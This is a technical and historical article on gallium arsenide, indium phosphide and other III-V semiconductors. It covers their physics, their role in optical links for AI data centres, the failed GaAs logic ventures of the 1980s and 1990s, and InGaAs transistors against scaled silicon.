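# Gallium arsenide and other III-V semiconductors in photonic and hybrid computing, and their part in AI bandwidth

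## What III-V semiconductors are, and what AI computers need to move

III-V semiconductors are crystals that combine an element from group III of the periodic table, such as gallium or indium, with an element from group V, such as arsenic, phosphorus or nitrogen. Gallium arsenide (GaAs) is the best known, and indium phosphide (InP) and gallium nitride (GaN) are the others that matter most for computing. Nearly all logic and memory chips are made of silicon, a group IV element. Electrons move faster through GaAs and InP than through silicon, and all three compounds emit light well, unlike silicon. But silicon is far cheaper, and manufacturers can put billions of working transistors on one piece of it.

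Engineers have tried to use III-V materials in computers since the 1970s. They first hoped to replace silicon in logic chips, but that failed commercially. The materials succeeded instead in optical communication, where III-V lasers send data through optical fibre. AI has made this a much bigger business, because companies train and run large models on thousands of processors that constantly exchange data. TrendForce's *InP Shortage Emerges as AI Optical Interconnect Bottleneck* reported that in 2026 the makers of InP lasers could not keep up with orders from AI data centres. Other companies are building processors that do arithmetic with light, which also need lasers. The need for a III-V material, and for GaAs in particular, varies by use, and much of that variation comes from the physics of the crystals.

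### Why gallium arsenide emits light and silicon hardly does

Electrons in a single atom can have only certain energies. When atoms join into a crystal, these energies spread out into bands. In a semiconductor, one band, the valence band, is almost full of electrons, and the next one up, the conduction band, is almost empty. No electron can have an energy between the two, and the width of this forbidden range is the band gap. It is measured in electronvolts (eV), where one electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in moving through a potential difference of one volt. The gap is 1.12 eV in silicon, 1.42 eV in GaAs and about 3.4 eV in GaN.

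A voltage can push electrons up into the conduction band, leaving holes (empty places) in the valence band. When an electron drops back into a hole, it releases roughly the energy of the gap, either as a photon (a particle of light) or as heat.

Whether an electron is likely to release its energy as light depends on momentum. In GaAs, the lowest point of the conduction band and the highest point of the valence band are at the same momentum. This is called a direct band gap, and it lets an electron drop to the valence band and release all the energy as a photon, as Kayali explains in *GaAs Material Properties*, a text from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Silicon has an indirect band gap, meaning the two points are at different momenta. A photon carries hundreds of times less momentum than the electron has to lose, so the electron can emit one only if a vibration of the crystal lattice (a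 phonon) takes up the difference at the same time, which rarely happens.

The difference is easy to put in numbers. Electrons and holes recombine into light at a rate

R = B × n × p

where n and p are the numbers of electrons and holes per cubic centimetre and B is a constant of the material. A data sheet from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, RPI's *Room temperature properties of semiconductors*, gives B as 10⁻¹⁰ cm³/s for GaAs and 10⁻¹² for silicon, and other measurements for silicon come out lower still. With 10¹⁸ carriers per cubic centimetre, an electron in GaAs lasts about 10 nanoseconds before it emits, against a microsecond in silicon on the same data sheet. That is long enough for nearly every electron in silicon to lose its energy as heat first. Noskov, Kotlyar and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Indirect Band Gap*, put the efficiency of plain silicon at about 10⁻⁶, or one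 photon for every million excited electrons.

The same team found a way around the momentum rule. They coated a silicon wafer with gold or copper particles about 1.2 nanometres across and shone a green laser on it. The wafer glowed about 100,000 times more brightly than bare silicon, and a comparison with GaAs under the same conditions implied an efficiency above 50%. They propose that light squeezed into so small a space has a wide spread of momentum, so the electron no longer needs the lattice vibration. The result is still some way from a data link, because a laser supplied the energy and a communication device would have to run on electric current. The glow also ranged from green to about 1 micrometre, and silicon absorbs most of that band.

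### From band gap to wavelength

A photon's energy fixes its wavelength. With the energy E in electronvolts and the wavelength λ in micrometres (µm),

λ ≈ 1.24 / E

For GaAs this gives 1.24 / 1.42 ≈ 0.87 µm, or 870 nanometres (nm). For InP, with a gap of about 1.34 eV, it gives about 0.93 µm. Both lie in the near infrared, just beyond what the eye can see.

Data links run at about 850, 1060, 1310 and 1550 nm, mostly because of the fibre. Glass fibre loses least light near 1550 nm, which suits long distances. Near 1310 nm the loss is a little higher, but slightly different wavelengths travel at almost the same speed, so pulses keep their shape. At 850 nm the loss is much higher. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) gives 2.3 decibels per kilometre for the usual fibre at 850 to 1060 nm, against under 0.3 for the fibre that 1310 nm links use. This hardly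 matters inside a data centre hall, because at 2.3 decibels per kilometre, 30 metres of fibre loses under 2% of the light.

The reach of 850 nm links is limited because light takes many paths at different speeds through their wide-cored fibre, which smears fast pulses. Kohli and Teissier put the limit at around 150 m for a 100-gigabit-per-second signal. Analysts at Yole Group give a limit of 100 m in the trade magazine Compound Semiconductor's *AI optics* (2026).

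Silicon's transparency is a second reason to use the longer wavelengths. Its band gap of 1.12 eV corresponds to about 1.11 µm, so light at 1310 or 1550 nm has too little energy to lift an electron across the gap and passes through. Engineers can therefore make silicon light guides for those wavelengths, but not for 850 nm light, which silicon absorbs. Light at 1060 nm similarly passes through a GaAs wafer, so a GaAs-based laser can emit through the back of its own chip.

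To reach a chosen wavelength, laser makers mix elements into an alloy with the right gap and grow a very thin layer of it on a crystal wafer, the substrate, in a process called epitaxy. The atoms in the layer need nearly the same spacing as those in the wafer, or the crystal fills with defects that suppress light emission. RPI lists spacings of 5.65 ångströms for GaAs, 5.87 for InP and 6.06 for indium arsenide. Adding indium to GaAs narrows the gap, which lengthens the wavelength, but also increases the atomic spacing.

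On a GaAs wafer, a GaAs layer a few nanometres thick between layers of aluminium gallium arsenide emits at 850 nm. This thin layer, called a quantum well, confines electrons and raises their energy slightly, which shortens the wavelength from GaAs's usual 870 nm. Adding a modest share of indium to the well moves the light to 1060 nm, but much more indium would cause too much strain. On an InP wafer, indium gallium arsenide with 53% indium has almost exactly the same atomic spacing as the wafer and a band gap near 0.75 eV, which corresponds to about 1.65 µm. Mixing in phosphorus or aluminium widens the gap again, so one family of alloys on InP covers both 1310 and 1550 nm.

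TrendForce calls InP irreplaceable for this reason, which is fair for today's products but too strong as a claim about physics. Quantum dots, which are tiny islands of indium arsenide, tolerate strain and defects better than flat layers do, and *High-power, electrically-driven continuous-wave 1.55-μm Si-based multi-quantum well lasers* describes "impressive progress" on GaAs-based quantum-dot lasers at 1.3 µm. GaAs might therefore compete with InP at 1310 nm, though InP has a much stronger position at 1550 nm.

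| Material | Band gap | Electron mobility (cm²/Vs) | Hole mobility (cm²/Vs) | Usual wafer diameter | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silicon | Indirect | 1,500 | 450 | 300 mm | Logic, memory, light guides |
| GaAs | Direct | 8,500 | 400 | 150 mm | Short-reach lasers, radio chips in phones |
| InP | Direct | 4,600 | 150 | 50 to 100 mm, moving to 150 mm | Lasers for 1310 and 1550 nm |
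| GaN | Direct | 1,500 | 30 | 100 to 200 mm, usually as a film on another crystal | LEDs, power and radio chips |

The mobilities, which measure how fast electrons or holes drift in a given weak electric field, are RPI's values for lightly doped crystals. Wafer size matters as much as the physical properties, because a 300 mm wafer has nine times the area of a 100 mm one, so a silicon factory gets far more chips from each pass through its machines. According to Compound Semiconductor, 80% of lasers in 2026 still start on InP wafers of 2, 3 or 4 inches (50 to 100 mm), because InP is brittle and hard to grow as large crystals without defects.

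### Where an AI computer moves data

The largest AI models have hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. No single processor can store them all or process them fast enough, so engineers split each model across many. They can divide every large matrix multiplication among several processors, which must then add up their partial results before any of them can start the next layer. They can also assign successive layers to different processors. Both methods require processors to exchange data constantly, and slow links between them can delay the computation.

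The data moves over three very different distances, and speed falls steeply with distance in systems built on Rubin, Nvidia's current flagship graphics processing unit (GPU) for AI. The figures come from Nvidia's specification for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 of these GPUs.

The shortest data link in an AI computer, between the processor and its memory, uses no III-V materials. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips mounted millimetres from the processor. Each Rubin GPU has eight of these stacks, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박 [Park], 2026). Together they hold 288 gigabytes and deliver 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s).

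The next level is the scale-up network, which joins a group of processors so tightly that they work almost as one. Nvidia's rack uses NVLink for this, at 3 TB/s per GPU in both directions combined. *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026) defines scale-up links as running from millimetres to several metres. Kohli and Teissier extend the range to about 30 m, since some companies now build groups that fill many racks. They estimate that scale-up traffic makes up over 80% of data-centre bandwidth during training.

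The scale-out network joins many groups into a cluster over distances from a metre to about 2 km. A Rubin GPU has 0.45 TB/s of bandwidth for it, again counting both directions together.

A GPU can read its entire 288-gigabyte memory in 15 milliseconds. Sending that much data to another GPU in the rack would take about a fifth of a second, and sending it to a GPU in another group would take about 1.3 seconds. In those 1.3 seconds the GPU could carry out more than 10¹⁶ low-precision operations, so programmers work to keep traffic off the slow links.

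Many articles still give higher memory and NVLink speeds for this chip. The Hungarian magazine PCWPlus reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had cut the memory speed from 22 to 19.2 TB/s and NVLink from 3.6 to 3 TB/s, and had raised the rack's scale-out bandwidth from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s (*Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*).

### Lanes, and the energy of a bit

Engineers build these links out of lanes, each a single electrical or optical channel that typically carries 100 or 200 gigabits per second today. A byte is eight bits, so NVLink's 3 TB/s is 24 terabits per second, or 12 in each direction. That takes 60 lanes each way at 200 gigabits per second. A designer could also use several hundred slower lanes, which need simpler electronics but more wires or fibres.

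The standard measure of a link's efficiency is the energy it uses to move one bit, in picojoules (pJ/bit), where a picojoule is a millionth of a millionth of a joule. The link's power follows directly:

power = data rate × energy per bit

Moving one terabit per second at 1 pJ/bit takes one watt. Kohli and Teissier estimate 5 pJ/bit for a passive copper cable at 200 gigabits per second per lane, including the circuits at both ends. Rubin's 24 terabits per second would therefore take 120 watts per GPU, or about 8.6 kilowatts for a rack of 72. They estimate 13.5 pJ/bit for a pluggable transceiver, a replaceable module that converts electrical signals to light and back. With these, the same traffic would take 324 watts per GPU, or about 23 kilowatts per rack. The scale-out network carries 3.6 terabits per second per GPU, for which pluggable transceivers would need about 49 watts.

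This largely explains why AI computers today use optics between racks, where traffic is lighter and copper cannot reach, and copper inside the rack, where its range of about a metre at these speeds is just enough. It also shows what optics would have to achieve to be used inside the rack. Published pJ/bit figures may not all include the same parts. Kohli and Teissier's 13.5 pJ/bit is made up of 10 for the module and 3.5 for the circuits that drive it, and a manufacturer might quote only the 10.

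### Three jobs for a III-V material

A III-V material could emit the light in these links, help compute with light, or switch electrical signals as a transistor, and it has a different competitor in each role.

III-V semiconductors have no serious competitor for emitting light. A silicon chip can guide, split and modulate light, and it can handle almost everything in an optical link except generating the light. The choice of III-V material depends mainly on wavelength and distance.

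An optical processor represents numbers by the brightness or phase of light and combines beams to compute sums of products, the basic operation of an AI model. The light still has to come from a III-V laser, but the rest of the circuit can be silicon or another material. To be competitive, the optical processor has to outperform an ordinary electronic processor such as Rubin, even with the overhead of every conversion between electrical and optical signals included.

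III-V materials compete directly with silicon in switching, but the mobility column in the table overstates their advantage. Kayali notes that electrons in GaAs are up to six times as mobile as in silicon in weak fields, but that the advantage may shrink to a factor of two at typical field strengths. Holes are slightly less mobile in GaAs than in silicon, at 400 against 450 cm²/Vs. That matters because CMOS, the silicon technology behind nearly all logic chips, pairs transistors that carry electrons with transistors that carry holes, so that an idle circuit draws almost no current. GaAs would speed up only the electron-carrying half of each pair, so the circuit would gain much less than the electron mobility suggests. This objection carried less weight in the 1970s, before CMOS had taken over, and the case for GaAs logic looked strong.

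## Gallium arsenide as a rival to silicon for logic chips, 1970s to 1995

Engineers of the 1970s expected GaAs chips to run several times faster than silicon ones, and their reasoning was sound as far as it went. A logic gate is a small circuit that combines binary inputs into one output. It takes time to switch because its transistors have to charge the wires and transistors that come after it. The delay is roughly

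delay ≈ C × V / I

where C is the capacitance to charge, V is the voltage swing between a 0 and a 1, and I is the current the transistor can deliver. Faster electrons increase I. GaAs also reduces C, because the undoped crystal barely conducts, so less charge collects between a transistor and the wafer underneath. McGeever (1995), in *Design of a Very High Speed Dynamic RAM in Gallium Arsenide*, puts its resistivity at about a thousand times silicon's. But McGeever adds that in a large logic chip the wires run so close together that they load one another, and the total capacitance can end up similar to silicon's.

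Estimates of the gain from GaAs depended on which silicon circuit it was compared with. Bell Labs researchers calculated in *A comparison of Si and GaAs E/D logic performance* (1985) that GaAs gates were 1.5 times as fast as silicon gates of the same non-complementary design and used a fifth of the power. GaAs logic was up to three times as fast as silicon CMOS with the same feature size.

Much of the early money came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which began funding GaAs work at the aerospace company Rockwell in 1973. According to Stevenson's *DARPA rattles up a half century*, the agency's director would pay for chips of 1,000 gates only if the team could first show a gate that used less than a milliwatt. Richard Eden and a colleague, who had just lost their places on the project, built one at night and on weekends, fitting their test devices into the strips of wafer that the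 saw would cut away. The programme that followed produced a parallel processor for 8-bit numbers in September 1980. Eden co-founded GigaBit Logic the next year, and another Rockwell veteran, Al Joseph, started Vitesse Semiconductor in 1984. The Los Angeles Times (1985) called this cluster of southern California firms "Gallium Gulch".

### A transistor without an insulator

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls the current through a channel between two others, the source and the drain. ("Gate" can also mean a whole logic circuit.) In a silicon transistor, a thin film of silicon dioxide insulates the gate from the channel. This film grows when a factory heats the silicon in oxygen, and the boundary between film and crystal is nearly free of defects. GaAs has no comparable oxide. The films engineers tried left surface defects that trapped charge and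 kept the gate from controlling the channel.

They therefore put the metal gate directly on the semiconductor, making a metal-semiconductor field-effect transistor, or MESFET. The metal drives electrons out of the crystal just below it, leaving a depleted layer that cannot conduct. If the channel is thin enough, this layer reaches the insulating wafer and the transistor is off. A positive gate voltage thins the layer and opens the channel. Engineers call this an enhancement transistor. If they add impurities that supply more electrons to the channel, they get a depletion transistor, which conducts even at zero volts and needs a negative voltage to switch it off. In the Vitesse process that McGeever used, the two types switch at about 0.23 and −0.87 volts.

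The metal gate and the semiconductor also form a diode, which is a serious drawback. Above about 0.6 volts, current flows from the gate into the channel, so signal voltages can't usefully go higher.

### Direct-coupled FET logic, step by step

The most widely used GaAs circuits, direct-coupled FET logic (DCFL), combined depletion and enhancement transistors. The simplest one, an inverter, has one of each in series, with the depletion transistor connected to a 2-volt supply and the enhancement transistor connected to ground. The output comes from the point where the two transistors meet.

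1. When the input is low, at about 0.1 volts, the lower transistor is off. The upper one is always on, because its gate connects to its own source, and it pulls the output up. The output would rise to nearly 2 volts, but the diode in the next circuit starts to conduct and holds it at about 0.6.
2. When the input is high, at 0.6 volts, both transistors conduct, and the output settles at a level that depends on their relative resistance. McGeever calculated that the upper one had to be 8.85 times as resistive as the lower to bring the output down to 0.1 volts. McGeever then used a ratio of 12, to allow for heat and for variation in manufacturing.
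3. With a second lower transistor beside the first, either input can pull the output low. This is a NOR gate, and designers can build any logic function from NOR gates alone.

A two-input NOR gate takes three transistors in DCFL and four in CMOS. The small voltage swing of half a volt makes DCFL fast but leaves little margin for error. A low signal of 0.1 volts is only 0.13 volts below the voltage at which the next transistor starts to turn on, and that voltage varies from one transistor to another.

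### The cost of an idle gate

In a DCFL inverter, current flows from the supply to ground in both states. With a high output it passes through the diode of the next circuit, and with a low output through the lower transistor. A gate that does nothing therefore uses about as much power as a busy one. CMOS gates of the period largely avoided this. The average power of a CMOS gate, nearly all of it spent on switching, is

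P = α × C × V² × f

where f is the clock frequency and α, the activity, is the share of clock cycles in which the gate draws a fresh charge from the supply.

In an illustrative comparison, a million GaAs gates that each draw 0.2 milliwatts use 200 watts, whatever the program is doing. A CMOS gate with an activity of 0.1, a capacitance of 10 femtofarads, a 3.3-volt supply and a 200 MHz clock uses 0.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 3.3² × 2 × 10⁸ watts, or about 2 microwatts, so a million of them use about 2 watts.

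The GaAs figure is realistic. The trade publication Tech Monitor reported just under 0.2 milliwatts per gate for Vitesse's third-generation process, and 8 to 12 watts for an earlier 30,528-gate chip, which works out to 0.26 to 0.39 milliwatts per gate. The CMOS figure favors silicon because 10 femtofarads assumes a small gate with a short wire. With 100 femtofarads and the 5-volt supply still common around 1990, the same formula gives 50 microwatts, which reduces the gap from a hundredfold to fourfold.

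Huff, Upton and colleagues went further in *The Aurora Project* and judged GaAs power comparable to that of CMOS above 200 MHz. Their view carries some weight because they had built GaAs microprocessors at the University of Michigan. But their first chip drew 11 watts with only 60,500 transistors, and a million transistors at that rate would need about 180 watts. Most of a large chip, especially its memory, is idle in any one cycle, and CMOS saves power in the idle parts. CMOS designers could also cut switching power by more than half by lowering the supply voltage from 5 to 3.3 volts. DCFL already had a swing of only half a volt, which left little room for a similar reduction.

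GaAs companies advertised low power in comparison with emitter-coupled logic (ECL), the fast and very power-hungry silicon circuits used in the biggest computers of the 1980s. Tech Monitor reported that Vitesse claimed up to twice the speed of ECL at a third to a quarter of the power for its first 10,000-gate chip. The claim was plausible, but CMOS was about to displace ECL too.

### No complementary logic, and poor wafers

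The obvious way to reduce idle power was a GaAs version of CMOS, but slow holes made this impractical. Silicon designers can compensate for slow holes by making the hole-carrying transistor in each pair somewhat wider. In GaAs, electrons are about 21 times as mobile as holes, so a transistor wide enough to compensate would add so much capacitance that the circuit would lose its speed advantage.

Complementary GaAs circuits, which pair electron-carrying transistors with hole-carrying ones, were attractive enough that people believed Seymour Cray, the best-known designer of supercomputers, had already built them. An engineer at MIPS Computer Systems checked Cray's patent and found no hole-carrying transistors in it, Johnson (1989) told an online forum in *GaAs CMOS in Cray-3*. Johnson wrote that published GaAs circuits with hole-carrying transistors used them only as low-power loads in memory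 cells. Complementary GaAs processes were still in development in 1995, according to McGeever.

The material was also a problem. Cray told a conference in 1988 that using it was "like working with potatoes", with soft spots, hard spots and eyes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Silicon's Speedier Cousins* (1989) quoted the remark and reported that a three-inch GaAs wafer cost $160 to $175, with processing and testing adding about $2,000. GaAs chips needed only about 12 patterning steps, against 20 or more for CMOS, so processing should have been cheap. But a three-inch wafer has about a third of the area of the five-inch wafers that silicon factories had long used, and defects ruined a larger share of its chips.

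The high power consumption and low transistor density of GaAs chips made each other worse. *Vitesse Semiconductor Corporation*, a US government review of a GaAs project the government had part-funded, explains that the wiring for the heavy supply current crowded out signal wiring, so fewer transistors fitted on a chip. Designers then needed several GaAs chips to match one silicon chip, and signals lost time travelling between them. Huff and colleagues put the loss at 45 to 55% of the clock cycle in a multi-chip processor, so making the transistors three times as fast would not help much.

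### DARPA and the Cray-3

DARPA tried to bring costs down by creating demand. It set up pilot production lines from 1982 and in 1989 chose nine defence contractors to put digital GaAs chips into eleven existing weapon systems as direct replacements for silicon. One project aimed to raise the speed of a reconnaissance satellite's computer from 75 million to 560 million operations a second without changing its software. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a forecast that sales of digital GaAs chips would grow from $127 million in 1989 to $656 million in 1993. The military was a natural customer because GaAs resists radiation and weapon makers would pay for speed, but it bought few chips by the silicon industry's standards.

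The most ambitious civilian project was the Cray-3, which Cray began in 1985. He aimed to make it 12 times as fast as the Cray-2, with a factor of three from GaAs logic and a factor of four from more processors. The planned clock period was 2 nanoseconds. Light travels only 60 centimetres in that time and signals in wires are slower, so Cray limited every wire to one foot. Since each GaAs chip held little logic, his team had to stack hundreds of bare chips into dense blocks and cool them in a bath of inert liquid.

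Seymour Cray first planned to start production of the Cray-3 in 1988 or 1989. Cray Research, the company he had founded, spun the project off as Cray Computer Corporation in 1989, and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory cancelled the only order in 1991. The new company delivered only one machine, to the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado, on 24 May 1993. *The future of GaAs in the CRAY-3 and CRAY-4 supercomputers* (Watts, 1993) gave its clock as 480 MHz and announced a successor at 1,000 MHz. NCAR's account, reproduced in *Cray-3 and Cray-4 Range*, described the 480 MHz clock as the fastest of any supercomputer then available. The machine used 90 kilowatts. It was on loan, and Steve Gombosi, who worked on it, recalls on the same page that NCAR never paid for it. Cray Computer Corporation filed for bankruptcy in March 1995, and NCAR switched the machine off the next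 day.

The Cray-3's failure is only limited evidence against GaAs. The clock came within 4% of its target, and the worst fault that NCAR's scientists found, a square-root circuit that gave a wrong answer for about one number in 65,000, was a design error that could have happened in silicon. Government demand for supercomputers also collapsed after the Cold War. But GaAs did contribute to the delays, which came partly from the machine's extremely dense packaging, needed largely because GaAs chips held so few transistors.

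### Vitesse changes customers

Vitesse came closest to making GaAs logic a business. Its main computer customer, Convex, supplied half of its revenue. Convex got a GaAs supercomputer to market before Cray did (Los Angeles Times, 1991). In 1994 the US government's Advanced Technology Program gave Vitesse $2 million, to which the company added $4.6 million, to develop a single-chip GaAs "supermicroprocessor" that would have removed the delays between chips.

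Vitesse gave up on the processor within a year. Convex was losing a lot of money, and the government review cites an estimate of up to $30 million for a new processor's compilers and other software. The program let Vitesse redirect its funding to transceivers for communication networks and chips for chip-testing machines. That work succeeded, and the new generation halved both the area and the power for a given function and held four times as much memory. Machines containing Vitesse's GaAs chips tested every Pentium that Intel built.

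Testing Intel's chips was a good niche for GaAs, because a tester has to be faster than the chip it tests and there are few testers. The review, which came from the program that had funded the work, concluded that the outlook "appears strong", but that judgment did not hold for long. According to Semiconductor Digest, Vitesse opened the first factory for six-inch GaAs wafers in 1998 and announced in 2003 that it would close the factory after failing to find a buyer.

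### Why CMOS won, and where GaAs stayed

CMOS was denser and cheaper than GaAs, used far less power when idle, and kept getting faster. Around 1990 Vitesse estimated that BiCMOS, a mix of CMOS and faster bipolar transistors, could not support clocks above 100 to 150 MHz. In 1995 Digital Equipment's Alpha 21164, a CMOS processor, ran at 300 MHz with 9.3 million transistors, compared with 160,000 in the second Michigan GaAs processor. Shrinking transistors also reduced the mobility advantage of GaAs, because the same voltage over a shorter channel makes a stronger electric field, and the advantage fades in strong fields. Interest in faster electrons returned after 2000, when researchers tried indium gallium arsenide as the channel of otherwise silicon-style transistors.

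GaAs survived in radio, where its weaknesses matter less. A phone's power amplifier needs only a few transistors, so density hardly matters, and the insulating wafer wastes little of a high-frequency signal. DARPA also helped, spending half a billion dollars on radio and radar chips between 1988 and 1995. Microwave Journal's *The road from RFIC to SoC* credits that programme with cutting production costs from $20 per square millimetre to under $1. Eden told Stevenson that the phone amplifier was the last thing he would have expected to win. Even so, the GaAs industry used 10 to 20 million square inches of material in 2005, compared with more than six billion for silicon.

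The other place it stayed was in light emitters, LEDs and lasers, where silicon had no faster generation coming.

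## III-V transistors against the continued scaling of silicon, 2000 to 2026

For about thirty years chipmakers reduced the size and supply voltage of silicon transistors together, so each new chip held more transistors without running much hotter. Around 2005 the voltage levelled off at about 1 volt, because a transistor never switches off completely. At room temperature, lowering the gate voltage by 60 millivolts cuts the leftover current tenfold at best, so a transistor designed to turn on at a lower voltage leaks far more when it is off. Lowering the supply voltage without also lowering the turn-on voltage slows the chip, because the gate has less voltage to turn the transistor on. By the mid-2000s logic chips were giving off about 100 watts per square centimetre, close to the most that manufacturers could afford to cool.

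Indium gallium arsenide (InGaAs) seemed to offer a way to lower the operating voltage, because a channel with faster electrons can carry the same current at a lower voltage, as IEEE Spectrum's *Compound Semiconductors Join the Race to Sustain Moore's Law* explained. Going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve the switching energy, which is proportional to V². In early measurements, electrons entered the channels of existing InGaAs radio transistors more than twice as fast as in silicon, at less than half the voltage.

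GaAs itself, the material used in the 1980s attempt, played little part this time. By 2003 researchers had found that depositing aluminium oxide on it one atomic layer at a time removed most of its poor natural oxide. But many of the remaining defects in GaAs have energies inside the band gap, where they trap charge as the transistor switches. Adding indium lowers the edge of the conduction band, so most of those defects lie above it and do less harm. Most groups planned to use germanium for the hole-carrying transistors, because holes move too slowly in every III-V compound.

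In November 2013 imec, a Belgian research institute that works with most of the large chipmakers, announced InGaAs FinFETs on a standard 300 mm silicon wafer. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin and the gate wraps around three sides of it. To make the transistors, the factory forms silicon fins surrounded by oxide, etches away most of the silicon to leave narrow trenches, and grows InP and InGaAs inside. The atoms of InGaAs are about 8% further apart than those of silicon, so defects form, but most of them stop at the trench walls. Dean Freeman, an analyst at Gartner, told IEEE Spectrum that InGaAs channels might appear in the 7-nanometre generation, then about four years away.

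### Fast electrons, but few of them

The current in a very short transistor is the charge that the gate gathers at the start of the channel, multiplied by the speed at which that charge moves:

I = Q × v

An electron's speed depends on its effective mass, which measures how hard it is to accelerate inside a crystal. In InGaAs, the effective mass is about 0.041 times the mass of a free electron, and in silicon it is about 0.19 times. Speed is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the effective mass, so electrons enter an InGaAs channel about 2.2 times as fast as a silicon one.

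A light mass also reduces the charge Q. Two electrons can't occupy the same state, and the number of states in each slice of energy is proportional to the mass. In a thin channel, silicon's conduction band also has two equally low points, called valleys, which double its number of states. Altogether, silicon has about nine times as many states as InGaAs. As the gate pulls electrons into InGaAs, they fill the few low states and then go into higher ones, which uses up gate voltage that would otherwise bring in more charge.

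Engineers treat this as a second capacitance, C_q, in series with that of the insulator, C_ox:

1/C = 1/C_ox + 1/C_q

For a thin channel C_q is about 67 microfarads per square centimetre, times the number of valleys, times the mass relative to a free electron. Balestra, Di Stasi and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of interface traps on the subthreshold performance of InGaAs nanosheet transistors*, built devices with an insulator equivalent to 0.88 nm of silicon dioxide, which makes C_ox about 3.9. With that insulator the simple model gives:

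| | Silicon | InGaAs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C_q (µF/cm²) | 25 | 2.7 |
| Combined C (µF/cm²) | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Relative speed | 1 | 2.2 |
| Relative current | 1 | about 1 |

The InGaAs transistor gathers half as much charge as the silicon one but moves it twice as fast, so the two carry the same current. With a 3.5 nm insulator, typical of much larger transistors, the same calculation gives InGaAs an advantage of more than 60% in current. The advantage therefore disappears as transistors shrink and their insulators get thinner. The model is crude because it leaves out confinement in a thin channel, which makes InGaAs electrons somewhat heavier and so restores some of the charge. But it captures what physicists call the density-of-states bottleneck. Because of this bottleneck, high mobility is "no longer a decisive factor for scaled devices", according to *First principles modeling of defects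 in the Al_2O_3/In_0.53Ga_0.47As system* (2016).

Compound Semiconductor's *Will III-Vs Make An Impact In Next-Generation CMOS* reported mixed results from full simulations presented at the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM) in December 2014. Samsung engineers modelled fins 6 nm wide and found that silicon gathered the most charge, indium arsenide had the fastest electrons, and InGaAs would not improve on silicon by enough. Enrico Caruso and colleagues at the University of Udine modelled an 11.7 nm gate and found that InGaAs carried about 30% more current than silicon at 0.5 volts, though its lead ended at about 0.55 volts. This fits the density-of-states bottleneck, because at low voltage the channel holds so few electrons that InGaAs has enough states for them.

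Caruso called the Udine figures an upper limit because the model left out electrical resistance outside the channel. It also left out electron tunneling straight from source to drain, which is easier for light electrons and which Caruso expected to be a major obstacle below 20 nm. A new material had to beat silicon by roughly 30 to 50% to justify a new manufacturing process, so even the upper limit was barely enough.

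### Mobility, leakage and defects

High electron mobility, the most quoted advantage of III-V materials, matters least in short channels. Mobility describes electrons that collide with the crystal many times as they cross the channel. In a channel about 20 nm long, many electrons cross without being scattered back, so reducing collisions further gains little. Yanning Sun's team at IBM found that the benefit of mobility above 500 cm²/Vs kept shrinking at gate lengths below 40 nm. Sun told Compound Semiconductor that values above 1,200 would add nothing significant in the 10 nm generation.

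InGaAs transistors leak more than silicon ones because the band gap of InGaAs is only two-thirds as wide. Near the drain, where the electric field is strongest, electrons can tunnel from the valence band into the conduction band even when the transistor is off. Cheng-Ying Huang and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara reduced this leakage by putting InP, which has a wider gap, next to the drain and by thinning the channel to 4.5 nm. This cut the off-current to 60 picoamperes per micrometre of channel width, still above the limits Huang gave of 30 for low-power chips and 15 for ultra-low-power ones. The thin channel also reduced the on-current.

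Contacts are a further weakness of III-V transistors. In the simulations of *Semi-Classical Monte Carlo Simulation of Contact Geometry, Orientation, and Ideality* (2019), an idealised InGaAs fin with perfect contacts responded to its gate at least twice as strongly as any other device. When the contacts reflected some electrons, silicon performed better for every contact shape. A more realistic InGaAs fin, whose electrons could also move into heavier valleys, performed worst in every case.

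Defects between the channel and the insulator have decreased a great deal since 2003 but remain. Balestra and colleagues found that their nanosheet transistors needed 92 millivolts of gate voltage to change the current tenfold, while their model gave 66 millivolts for the same device without defects. Cutting the current by a factor of 10,000 therefore takes 0.37 volts in the real device and 0.26 in the defect-free one. With a 0.5-volt supply, that leaves 0.13 volts to drive the on-current instead of 0.24.

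### Two transistors, nine years apart

Intel's 2009 InGaAs transistor was some of the best evidence for the material. It had a 75 nm gate and was built on a silicon wafer. At 0.5 volts and equal leakage, it carried more current than silicon transistors of similar size. The silicon figures were estimates scaled down from higher voltages, but the result still brought more groups into the field.

*High Performance InGaAs Gate-All-Around Nanosheet FET on Si* (Frank, Bruce and colleagues, 2018) described an IBM transistor with a 39 nm gate wrapped all the way around a sheet of InGaAs about 10 nm thick. It carried 355 microamperes per micrometre of width at 0.5 volts, the most at the time for any III-V transistor on silicon with a gate under 50 nm.

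Intel's 14 nm silicon process, in production since 2014, had gates of about 20 nm and delivered roughly 1,000 microamperes per micrometre at 0.7 volts. At 0.5 volts it might deliver 500 to 600. By this rough comparison, a mass-produced silicon transistor with half the gate length was ahead of the best laboratory InGaAs transistor at the voltage where InGaAs should have been strongest.

The manufacturing case for III-V transistors was also weak. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Still Waiting For III-V Chips*, machines that grow germanium layers processed only 10 to 15 wafers an hour, and those for III-V layers processed about half as many. Most of the III-V machines took wafers of 150 mm or less. Arsenic could also contaminate other wafers in the factory. Mark Bohr, who directed process architecture at Intel, pointed out that one process has to supply both very fast and very low-leakage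 transistors, and that III-V materials would harm the low-leakage ones most. Dave Hemker of the equipment maker Lam Research described the industry's attitude: "I’m not going to do it unless I absolutely have to."

### What silicon did instead

Chipmakers found other ways to improve silicon transistors. From the 90 nm generation they strained the crystal, squeezing or stretching it so that holes and electrons move faster. Later they mixed germanium into the channels of some hole-carrying transistors. This was a much smaller change than switching to InGaAs, because germanium is a group IV element that silicon factories already used.

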